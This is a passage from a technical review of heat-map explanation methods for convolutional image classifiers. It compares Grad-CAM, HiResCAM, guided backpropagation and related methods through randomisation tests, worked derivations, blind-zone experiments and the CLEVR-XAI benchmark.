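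Binder and colleagues suggest two changes to the test. The first is to measure change only in the parts of the image to which the lower layers respond. The second is to work out which part of the score the random weights can affect, for instance by leaving out what passes through a shortcut connection, and to compare only the maps of that part. Both require knowledge of the particular architecture, and Binder and colleagues admit that the test could then no longer be applied to an arbitrary network without adjustment. Yona and Greenfeld's custom tasks are a third option, with the similar drawback that someone has to design each task.

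In practice, researchers have mostly made smaller changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. In its tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps had almost no similarity to the original maps once all the convolutional and fully connected layers were random, but the paper says this "does not imply that they are faithful".

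### Results for the Grad-CAM family

Results differ greatly among the many variants of Grad-CAM. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) ran the cascading test on a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans. They used 60 images and repeated the randomisation five times. The numbers below are average absolute rank correlations with the original map. SVD-Fusion CAM is their own method, which weights the feature maps by the dominant patterns in the gradient and combines two layers.

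| | Only the classifier head random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

Eigen-CAM computes its map from the activations alone and never uses the classifier head, so randomising the head can't change the map, and its score in the first column was guaranteed.

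LayerCAM uses gradients, but it sets the negative ones to zero before multiplying them by the activations. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients when it computes its weights. Discarding them probably explains both methods' high correlations, for much the same reason that guided backpropagation gives similar pictures for different classes. If all the weights are positive, the sum of the feature maps is bright wherever they are active, whatever the head has learned, whereas a mix of random positive and negative weights can produce almost any pattern.

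LayerCAM was nevertheless the best of the existing methods at finding the tumour. The brightest point of its map lay inside the tumour in 30.7% of the images, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of its value as an explanation, because the map hardly changed when the network could no longer classify anything.

The correlations of about 0.3 for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could arise even if none of the original map survived. They are averages of absolute values, so positive and negative correlations don't cancel out, and even unrelated maps have an average above zero. The network's last feature maps have only 64 cells, and neighbouring cells tend to have similar values. If each map had the equivalent of ten independent cells, two unrelated maps would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.27. The results also varied between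 repetitions by up to 0.14 in the deeper stages, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues don't rank the methods that respond to randomisation.

Grad-CAM gave a similar result in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a network that detects diseases on apple leaves. Over 40 images, the correlation with the original map was 0.39 when the classifier was randomised and 0.18 when the whole network was. The study also tested SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradient maps over several noisy copies of the image. Its correlation was 0.75 with the classifier randomised and 0.81 with the last block of features randomised as well. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomised. *FedXCrop* therefore concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test.

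Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad changes substantially in the label test, so SmoothGrad's result may depend on the test and the network. The apple-leaf result also fits the argument about noise. Averaging removes much of the noise from a gradient map, and what remains may depend more on the image than on the classifier. *FedXCrop* does not report figures for the plain gradient on the same network, which are needed to confirm this.

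### What a pass is worth

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. But a test is necessary only if the random weights change the behaviour that the map is supposed to explain. Randomising the whole classifier head does this, but randomising one layer of a ResNet may not. A method that fails the test when the head is randomised can't explain why the network chose one class over another, though it may still show which parts of the image the lower layers respond to.

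A method can pass all three tests without explaining anything about the network. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the noise as a heat map. Any change to the weights would give a completely different picture, so the program would pass. Grad-CAM is much better than this program, and its results are good evidence that its maps depend on what the network has learned, but they are not evidence that the places it highlights are the ones that raised the score.

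## Why can Grad-CAM highlight places that did not raise the score?

Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradient over all cells and uses that average as the map's weight everywhere in the image. But the same feature can affect the score differently in different places. For example, blue may raise the score for "aeroplane" at the top of a photograph and have no effect at the bottom. A single weight can't represent this difference, so Grad-CAM can highlight a cell that had no effect on the score or even lowered it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces the error to the averaging step and proposes HiResCAM, which omits it.

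### What averaging does to the weights

Suppose a network's last layer has one feature map with two cells, whose activations are 4 and 2. The classifier head multiplies them by 3 and −1 and adds the results, so the score is 12 − 2 = 10. The score's gradients with respect to the two cells are the head's weights, 3 and −1. Grad-CAM averages these to 1 and multiplies both cells by it, which gives the map 4, 2. The second cell lowered the score by 2, but the map shows it as raising the score, half as strongly as the first cell.

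With the same activations, other weights give the following.

| Head's weights | Score | True contributions | Average weight | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 18 | 12, 6 | 3 | 12, 6 |
| 3, 0 | 12 | 12, 0 | 1.5 | 6, 3 |
| 3, −1 | 10 | 12, −2 | 1 | 4, 2 |
| 3, −3 | 6 | 12, −6 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Grad-CAM is correct only when the two weights are equal. If the weights are 3 and 0, the second cell can't affect the score whatever its activation is, but Grad-CAM still gives it half the value it gives the first. The same thing happens in full-sized networks that researchers have built to ignore part of the image. If the weights are 3 and −3, their average is zero and the map is blank, even though the score is 6 and the first cell contributed 12.

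Whenever the map isn't blank, its first cell is twice as bright as its second, because the activations are 4 and 2. Draelos and Carin point out that this holds in general. A weighted feature map keeps the relative sizes of its activations, and the weight either preserves all their signs or reverses all of them. A real network adds up hundreds of weighted feature maps, so the final map can have a pattern that none of them has alone. If $w_{kp}$ is the derivative of the score with respect to feature map $k$ at cell $p$, $\bar w_k$ is its average over the cells and $A^k_p$ is the activation, then averaging changes the value at cell $p$ by

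$$\sum_k (\bar w_k - w_{kp})\,A^k_p$$

A feature map adds nothing to this error where it is inactive, or if the score's derivative with respect to it is the same everywhere. Errors from different feature maps can also cancel. The error is likely to be large where a feature map is strongly active and the derivative there is very different from the map's average derivative.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the same loss geometrically. They put the derivatives in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every entry in a column with the column's average, which assumes that each feature matters equally everywhere. They prove that the averaged table is never closer to the original, by the sum of squared differences, than the best approximation in which all columns share a single spatial pattern. The two are equally close only if the dominant pattern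 is uniform. For a small lesion it usually isn't, because the relevant gradients are concentrated in a few cells and averaging dilutes them with the background.

Blank maps also occur in practice. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* used a network that keeps a separate weight for each cell. Positive and negative gradients cancelled so much that Grad-CAM gave a usable map for only 1 of 30 test cases, while HiResCAM gave usable maps in every configuration tried. A user can see that a blank map has failed, but can't tell from the map alone that a bright region covers the wrong cells.

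### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_p = \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_p}\,A^k_p$$

where $s$ is the class score. In the example above this gives 3·4 = 12 and −1·2 = −2, which are the true contributions. The calculation needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin prove that the map is correct for any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The score of such a network is

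$$s = b + \sum_p \sum_k w_{kp}\,A^k_p$$

where $b$ is the class's bias. The derivative of the score with respect to $A^k_p$ is therefore $w_{kp}$. Substituting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives $H_p = \sum_k w_{kp} A^k_p$, and so

$$s = b + \sum_p H_p$$

Each cell's value is exactly the amount the cell adds to the score. Setting all the activations in cell $p$ to zero would lower the score by $H_p$, or raise it by $|H_p|$ if $H_p$ is negative. The bias belongs to no cell, and it can safely be left out because it is the same for every image.

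The proof is short because the head is a linear regression on the activations. In a regression with two inputs, the terms $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ fully account for a prediction, and HiResCAM displays the same kind of terms. HiResCAM is also gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Saturation can make gradient times input misleading for a whole network, but a linear head doesn't saturate.

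The guarantee applies to contributions measured relative to an activation of zero, so HiResCAM depends on the zero point of each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, and lacks implementation invariance for the same reason. Clipping negative values for display would also hide the −2 in the example.

With a deeper head, HiResCAM can make the same kind of mistake as Grad-CAM. Suppose the last feature map has a single cell with activation $a = 4$, and the head has two layers:

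$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3), \qquad s = 10 - 2h_1 + 3h_2$$

The hidden units have values 4 and 1, so the score is 10 − 8 + 3 = 5. Near $a = 4$ both units are on, the derivative is −2 + 3 = 1, and HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 4. If the activation were zero, the score would be 10, so HiResCAM shows the cell as having raised the score when it actually lowered it by 5. As in the saturation examples, the derivative describes only the effect of a small change in the activation.

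Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on VGG-16. That network has three fully connected layers, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only places that raised its score. HiResCAM also loses this guarantee when applied to an earlier convolutional layer, because the remaining convolutional layers then become part of the head. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that reliably distinguishes classes and has such a guarantee for every convolutional network. For sensitive uses, they recommend using CAM on a network with global average pooling, or HiResCAM on one with a single fully connected layer.

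### Networks in which averaging is harmless

In a network with global average pooling, the head has one weight $w_k$ for each feature map, and pooling divides it evenly among the map's $Z$ cells, so the derivative is $w_k/Z$ at every cell. Averaging these equal derivatives doesn't change them, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map before clipping, and both match CAM after rescaling.

ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, all widely used classifiers, have this design, so the objection about averaging doesn't apply to Grad-CAM at their last layer. A cell with a positive value there did raise the score. The results in *FAME* fit this. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested several ImageNet classifiers, including three ResNets, and reported the same overlap with the labelled objects for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at all three brightness cut-offs, for example 38.76% at the lowest.

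The equality holds only if the chosen feature maps feed directly into the pooling. If they are the activations just before a final ReLU, the derivative is $w_k/Z$ where the unit is on and zero where it is off, so it varies between cells. This may explain why Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues got different results from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on EfficientNet, which normally has a nonlinear function between its last convolution and its pooling. The averaging error also occurs at earlier layers of a ResNet.

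Networks that skip the pooling and give each cell its own weight tend to be used where position matters, as in aligned photographs of faces, where the eyes are always in about the same place. Zhang and Günther found that Grad-CAM's maps for such face-recognition networks were spatially inconsistent. They also deleted pixels from photographs of people wearing glasses, starting with those that a map ranked highest. For the deepest network, average accuracy was 72.6% with Grad-CAM's ranking and 60.4% with that of a variant that combines gradients and activations cell by cell. The lower accuracy suggests that the variant found pixels that mattered more, although deletion tests have their own problems.

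### Experiments on photographs

The two methods give identical maps on the usual versions of ResNet and DenseNet, so Draelos and Carin modified these networks to compare the methods. They took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added another convolutional layer with 512 feature maps, and replaced the pooling head with one fully connected layer. They trained both networks on 7,087 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and an extension of it, which cover 20 classes of object. They tested the maps on 1,449 other images, in which people had outlined the objects.

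First they measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. For HiResCAM it was 0 for every class and both networks. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet. The proof guarantees the zeros, because for these networks the true contributions are by definition what HiResCAM computes. The experiment therefore measures how much the two methods differ. It shows that the averaging error occurs for every class in trained networks, but not how often it would mislead someone.

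They then measured how well the maps covered the objects using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover together. They chose the best brightness cut-off separately for each method, class and network.

| | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

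Grad-CAM did better overall, but on the DenseNet, HiResCAM had higher overlap for 9 of the 20 classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%).

Crowd workers also found Grad-CAM's maps more appealing in some respects. Draelos and Carin showed them 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM for the same image and class, without saying which was which. Five workers judged each pair on which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. In total, 42 people gave 3,750 answers. Workers picked Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM as bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother or rounder for all 20, and as more focused for 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers named Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% named HiResCAM.

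Averaging can enlarge a map, just as it highlighted the second cell in the example with weights 3 and 0. If a feature responds to fur all over a dog but raises the score only around the head, Grad-CAM spreads the weight over the whole dog. The map then covers more of the dog but is a less accurate description of the network. In one VOC photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also raised the score for "potted plant". Most people would probably prefer the tidier Grad-CAM map, even though it left out some of the evidence.

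Overlap with the object can't measure faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an error that moved some brightness from the tracks onto the train would raise the map's IoU with the train. Draelos and Carin therefore reject IoU as a test of whether an explanation is correct. Asking people which map is more focused on the object has the same flaw, because they are in effect estimating the overlap by eye.

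They do accept IoU as a way to assess a network once the map has been proven faithful, so they take HiResCAM's low overlaps as a sign that their networks relied partly on background and other objects. But a map that highlighted only a dog's face would also have a low IoU, even if the network ignored the background. The share of the highlighted area that lies outside the object would be better evidence.

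Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues provide another case in which a less exact map located objects better. Their SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the dominant patterns in the table of derivatives and so discards much of it. The strongest pattern accounted for 30–35% of the table's sum of squares, and the five strongest together for 63–69%. To score each map, they divided the share of its brightness that fell inside the target by the share of the image that the target covered, so a uniform map would score 1. On brain scans with tumours, using a single layer, their method scored 2.19, HiResCAM 2.02 and Grad-CAM 1.65. SVD-Fusion CAM therefore located tumours better than HiResCAM, which keeps all the derivatives and has no error by their theorem. HiResCAM also did better than Grad-CAM, both here and on PASCAL VOC, so even the ranking by localisation depends on the measure and the network.

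### Chest scans

In medicine, the averaging error can make a network that works correctly look faulty. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) trained a network, AxialNet, to detect 80 kinds of abnormality using 36,316 CT scans. AxialNet divides a scan into 135 groups of three adjacent slices and passes each group through the same convolutional layers. A single fully connected layer then scores each group for every abnormality, and the scan's score for an abnormality is the average over the groups.

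The proof for HiResCAM extends to this design, because averaging the groups' scores only divides every derivative by the number of groups. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives both across groups and within each group. Averaging across groups causes no error because all the groups share the same weights, so the error comes from averaging within each group.

Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall in example scans for three lung findings: ground-glass (a hazy patch), opacity and aspiration. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. For three other findings, such as honeycombing, the two methods gave similar maps. Draelos and Carin suspect that the lung findings activate features that respond to light grey. The heart is a lighter grey than the lung tissue beside it, so these features are most active there. A fully connected layer can let light grey raise the score in the lungs but not in the heart.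 Grad-CAM applies a single weight to each feature across the whole scan, so it can't make that distinction. A radiologist who saw the Grad-CAM map might reject the network in the mistaken belief that it relied on areas outside the lungs.

They also measured what share of the highlighted area lay in the organs where each abnormality can occur. The share was 27.6% for HiResCAM and 21.4% for Grad-CAM. But this comparison favours HiResCAM, because the network was trained with a penalty on positive HiResCAM values outside those organs. For the same network trained without the penalty, the figures were 20.7% and 20.1%. For a different network with the CAM design, where the two methods should agree, both scored 15.7%.

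The figures are more useful for comparing the network before and after adding the penalty. Since HiResCAM is exact for the last layer, its rise from 20.7% to 27.6% shows that more of the evidence now came from cells over the right organs. Grad-CAM rose only from 20.1% to 21.4%, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the penalty did very little.

HiResCAM also helped to find a probable fault in the network trained without the penalty. For an overweight patient with atherosclerosis (hardened arteries) of the great vessels, the network relied on fat in the body wall. It gave this patient a probability 170% above average, but gave a thinner patient with clearly visible deposits in the vessel a probability only 108% above average. With the penalty, the map shifted towards the vessel and the thinner patient's probability rose to 157% above average.

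### From cells to pixels

Even a map that gives the exact contribution of every cell doesn't show which pixels produced each cell's activations. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all rely on the assumption that these are the pixels directly underneath the cell. Draelos and Carin call this acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But their proof doesn't cover this assumption, because the "locations" that HiResCAM is guaranteed to show are cells in the last feature maps.

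The part of the image that can influence a cell is called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in pixels:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions the window moves at each step in layer $i$. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide. When Grad-CAM stretches the 14 × 14 grid over a 224 × 224 image, each cell covers a square only 16 pixels wide, about 1/150 of the receptive field's area. Deeper networks have larger receptive fields, 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 1,027 in ResNet-101, so a cell's activations can depend on the entire image.

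The architecture does not require the cell and the responsible pixels to line up. A filter with weights (1, 0, 0) copies the activation on its left. Ten such layers would move the information ten positions to the right, and the map would highlight the wrong part of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in the worst case a map may not highlight the responsible pixel at all. It also notes that CAM maps for DeepLab, a network whose filters skip over pixels, can look like a checkerboard even when the image has an object in only one place, because the pattern reflects the shape of the receptive field.

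Usually the misalignment is less severe, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more routes to the cell. With two layers of three-pixel filters, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With 20 such layers, the field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the routes start from the middle 15 pixels. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in the pixels' influence, which has a bell-shaped distribution and occupies only a fraction of the full field. This helps explain why enlarged maps often highlight the right object.

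*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) uses this finding to enlarge the map. It spreads each cell's value over the image as a bell-shaped blob the size of the effective receptive field, instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. The resulting map better reflects how imprecise the location is, but the method still assumes that the influence is centred on the cell.

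Zhang and Günther tested that assumption by changing an image in small steps to bring the activations of one cell in a 7 × 7 grid towards zero. The pixels that changed most showed what the cell depended on. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a shallow face-recognition network, the cells matched the regions beneath them fairly well. In two deeper ones, cells in the top row of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

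The evidence is a few example pictures, and the pixels that most easily deactivate a cell aren't necessarily the ones that activated it. Still, the examples are enough to show that the assumption can fail in trained networks. This matters for finding shortcuts, because the activation of a bright cell over a sheep may come partly from the surrounding grass, and even an exact HiResCAM map doesn't separate the two sources.

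AxialNet avoids this problem between groups of slices because it processes each group separately, so no information can pass from one group to another before the final average. If a group's output raised the score, then the slices in that group of the scan raised it. It remains uncertain which pixels within a slice were responsible.

The coarse grid also causes a problem for small targets. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target should cover about four cells, two in each direction, because the brightest point may miss a smaller target that can fall between cell centres. A tumour that fills 2% of an image covers only 1.3 cells of an 8 × 8 grid. When they added a layer with a finer grid, the brightest point fell inside the smallest objects 21 percentage points more often, but inside the largest only 1 point more often.

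An earlier layer has smaller cells and smaller receptive fields, so the map lines up better with the image. But more of the network lies above that layer, and HiResCAM loses its guarantee. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved to earlier layers of a ResNet.

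## How do the methods do when the right answer is known in advance?

Nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary photograph, because a person can outline a dog but can't say which pixels a network with millions of weights used to recognise it. Some researchers have therefore built networks or tasks whose design determines part of the correct map. One way is to cut a region's connections to the class score, so that any brightness the map shows in that region is an error. Another is to ask a question whose answer depends on only one object in the image.

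Cutting a region's connections to the score is stricter than blacking out its pixels, because a disconnected region can't affect the score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) points out that a black patch can still affect the network through its shape and position.

### Grad-CAM on a half-blind random network

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even in a part of the image that doesn't affect the network's output. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max-pooling, and a single linear layer that gives every pooled cell its own weight. They set the weights for the lower half of the cells to zero and drew the filters and the remaining weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0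 and standard deviation $\tau$.

The feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. Let $m$ be the image patch under cell $(i,j)$ and $L_{ij}$ the cell's value in the Grad-CAM map. If $V$ is greater than 20, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. The proof has four steps:

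1. Grad-CAM's weight for a filter is the sum of that filter's weights in the linear layer, divided by $hw$. Half of these are zero and the rest are random, so the sum is Gaussian with mean 0.
2. The activations don't depend on the linear layer. For any fixed set of filters, the weighted sum of activations at a cell is therefore also Gaussian with mean 0. Its standard deviation grows with the activations at that cell.
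3. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the negative half of this distribution. The average of what remains is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive.
4. The standard deviation depends on the sum of the squared activations. By Chebyshev's inequality, this sum is at least half its expected value with a probability of at least $1 - 20/V$.

Only the last step requires more than 20 filters. With 20 or fewer, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative, but the first three steps give a positive expected value even for a single filter. With many filters, the true expected value is about 1.4 times the bound.

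The derivation doesn't depend on whether the cell is in the visible half. A patch in the blind half, where the correct value is exactly zero, therefore gets the same expected value as an equally bright patch in the visible half. The theorem doesn't imply that Grad-CAM gives higher values to the blind half. Before clipping, the sum at any active cell is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The result applies only to untrained networks with a single linear layer as the head. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defended the restriction to untrained networks by citing work in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but that happens only under certain conditions. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau left out this defence and called the focus on initialisation the main limitation. An untrained network's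 answers also have no correct explanation beyond the fact that some regions can't affect them. Their second experiment therefore used a trained network.

### A trained network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max-pooling layer from VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. They fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero and then trained the network on ImageNet.

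Each cell has a large receptive field, so the top five rows of cells still receive information from well below their own position. With the 196-pixel field calculated earlier for VGG-16, the fifth row reaches down to about pixel row 170, so the bottom 54 rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the score. The network still had a top-five accuracy of 87.0% and a top-one accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same network without the cut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to ImageNet objects usually being in the middle of the picture.

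They then made two sets of 100 images, one for each of 100 animal classes. Each image has one animal in view and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The seam is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit.

Each map's score is the square root of the sum of its squared values in the blind zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the average score as a percentage.

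| | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each percentage is the square root of the blind zone's share of the map's summed squares, so a uniformly bright map would score 49, not 24. A score of 22.7 means the blind zone holds about 5% of the summed squares. Grad-CAM therefore does much better than a uniform map, while Eigen-CAM, which ignores the classifier head, does slightly worse.

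Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how the score changes when the image is masked with that map, and Ablation-CAM by how far the score falls when the map is removed. Both produce the same error as Grad-CAM because they also give each feature map a single weight.

The scores probably overstate how much brightness ordinary photographs would produce in the blind zone, because the test images put a second animal exactly where it would raise the scores most. But the scores also miss errors outside the blind zone, since nine of the 14 rows of cells have no connection to the output and only the lowest three or four of them lie over it.

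### Why HiResCAM scores zero

HiResCAM's proof of correctness covers only heads with a single fully connected layer, and this network has three. The zero follows from a weaker property. Let $z_j$ be the value entering unit $j$ of the first fully connected layer, and $W_{j,kp}$ the weight connecting it to feature map $k$ at cell $p$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_p} = \sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}\,W_{j,kp}$$

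For a disconnected cell, every $W_{j,kp}$ is zero, so the derivative is zero regardless of the later layers. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, so it assigns the cell a value of zero. Grad-CAM replaces the cell's zero derivative with the average derivative over the whole feature map.

So the perfect score doesn't show that HiResCAM's values in the connected cells are right. With three layers above them, those values can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

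HiResCAM's map also has a visible fault. After enlargement, it is blank from pixel row 89 downwards, 61% of the image. Rows 89 to 170 can affect the network's score through the receptive fields of the upper cells, but HiResCAM always shows them as zero. The fault comes from assuming that a cell's activation belongs to the pixels underneath it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it doesn't affect their evaluation score, which penalises only brightness in the blind zone.

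### Guided backpropagation on disconnected images

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, but the earlier *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) did, using a similar design. It put four ImageNet pictures in a 2 × 2 grid. In its DiFull test, each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier head, so the other three can't affect its score. The top-left and bottom-right pictures show the same class, but a map for the top-left score should highlight only the top-left picture.

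The test measured the fraction of a map's positive values that fell in the correct quarter, using 2,000 maps per method on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Guided backpropagation was almost perfect. Grad-CAM highlighted both pictures of the repeated class, because it gives each feature map a single weight, which can't distinguish them. Later tests on deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, gave similar results.

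Guided backpropagation passes this test for the same reason that HiResCAM scores zero in the blind zone. It discards some signals on the backward pass, but it never sends one through a connection that doesn't exist. A method that reproduced the whole top-left picture for every class would also pass.

On ordinary grids, where one network sees four pictures of different classes, the ranking reversed. Grad-CAM at the last layer located the right picture well. Guided backpropagation at the pixels did poorly, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the right picture as inside it. The plain gradient also did poorly, so the poor result isn't specific to the backward ReLU. The correct answer is also less certain on these grids, since in one of them, features of a second dog of a different breed affected the score for the first dog's breed.

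### Questions about a single object

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, specifies which object decides the answer. It consists of 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The simpler part of the benchmark has 39,761 questions, each about one object, and the program that draws the scene also gives that object's exact outline.

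The network passes the image through four convolutional layers and combines every pair of cells in the last feature maps with an encoding of the question. Fully connected layers then process the pairs, add up the results and choose one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total brightness that lies on the target object. For rank accuracy, they took as many of the brightest pixels as the object has pixels and counted the share that lay on it. These are the averages for correctly answered simple questions:

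| | Mass on target | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
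| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Guided backpropagation tied for fifth by mass and third by rank among the eleven methods tested. Grad-CAM came last on both measures. The order was much the same on the 100,000 more complex questions, which can involve comparisons and spatial relations.

The comparison makes all the methods look better than they otherwise would, because Arras and colleagues used the correct outlines to choose each one's best settings. With the usual black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients would have had a mass accuracy of only 0.27. They also discarded the questions for which Grad-CAM's map was blank.

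Over all the simple questions, Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy was 0.01, so for half of them almost none of the brightest pixels lay on the target. Its coarse maps put it at a disadvantage with small objects, and its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 for objects of more than 1,000 pixels. But coarseness alone would hardly explain such a low median. Arras and colleagues attribute the low score to the averaging step, which dilutes the gradient. That is plausible for this network, because "cyan" matters for the object in question and much less elsewhere.

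Guided backpropagation's lead over the plain gradient also depends on object size. For the larger objects, the plain gradient put more of its mass on the target (0.82) than guided backpropagation did (0.76).

### How a map can follow the question and ignore the class

Arras and colleagues consider these results the opposite of those from Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation takes the network too far from the prediction being explained. But the two findings are compatible, because they concern different changes.

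Changing the target class in VGG-16 from "tiger cat" to "boxer" leaves the forward pass the same and changes only where the backward pass starts, which hardly affects guided backpropagation's map. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question also changes the forward pass, because the encoded question affects which units in the fully connected layers switch on. Guided backpropagation sends signals only through units that are on, so its map can move from the sphere to a cube even if the method is insensitive to which answer is being explained.

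The same distinction helps explain why excitation backpropagation scores highly. It uses the z⁺ rule in every layer, and Sixt and colleagues proved that this rule makes signals from different classes end up pointing in the same direction. But that direction depends on the activations, which depend on the question. Arras and colleagues suggest instead that the problem may become serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer network.

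One could test whether the maps depend on the answer by comparing those for "metal" and "rubber" on the same image and question. The correct outline can't be used for this test, because it marks the same sphere for both answers. A map that didn't depend on the answer at all could therefore get a perfect score on CLEVR-XAI.

Arras and colleagues also argue that sensitivity to class may be an overstated goal for ordinary image classifiers. They reason that such a network detects all the important features in the same way whatever the class, and only the final linear layer assigns them to classes, so similar maps for different classes would be unsurprising. This is a fair description of much of the network, but the last layer does distinguish "boxer" from "tiger cat". Grad-CAM's maps differ between classes in the same networks, so the networks alone don't explain why guided backpropagation's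 maps are similar.

### Networks with weights set by hand

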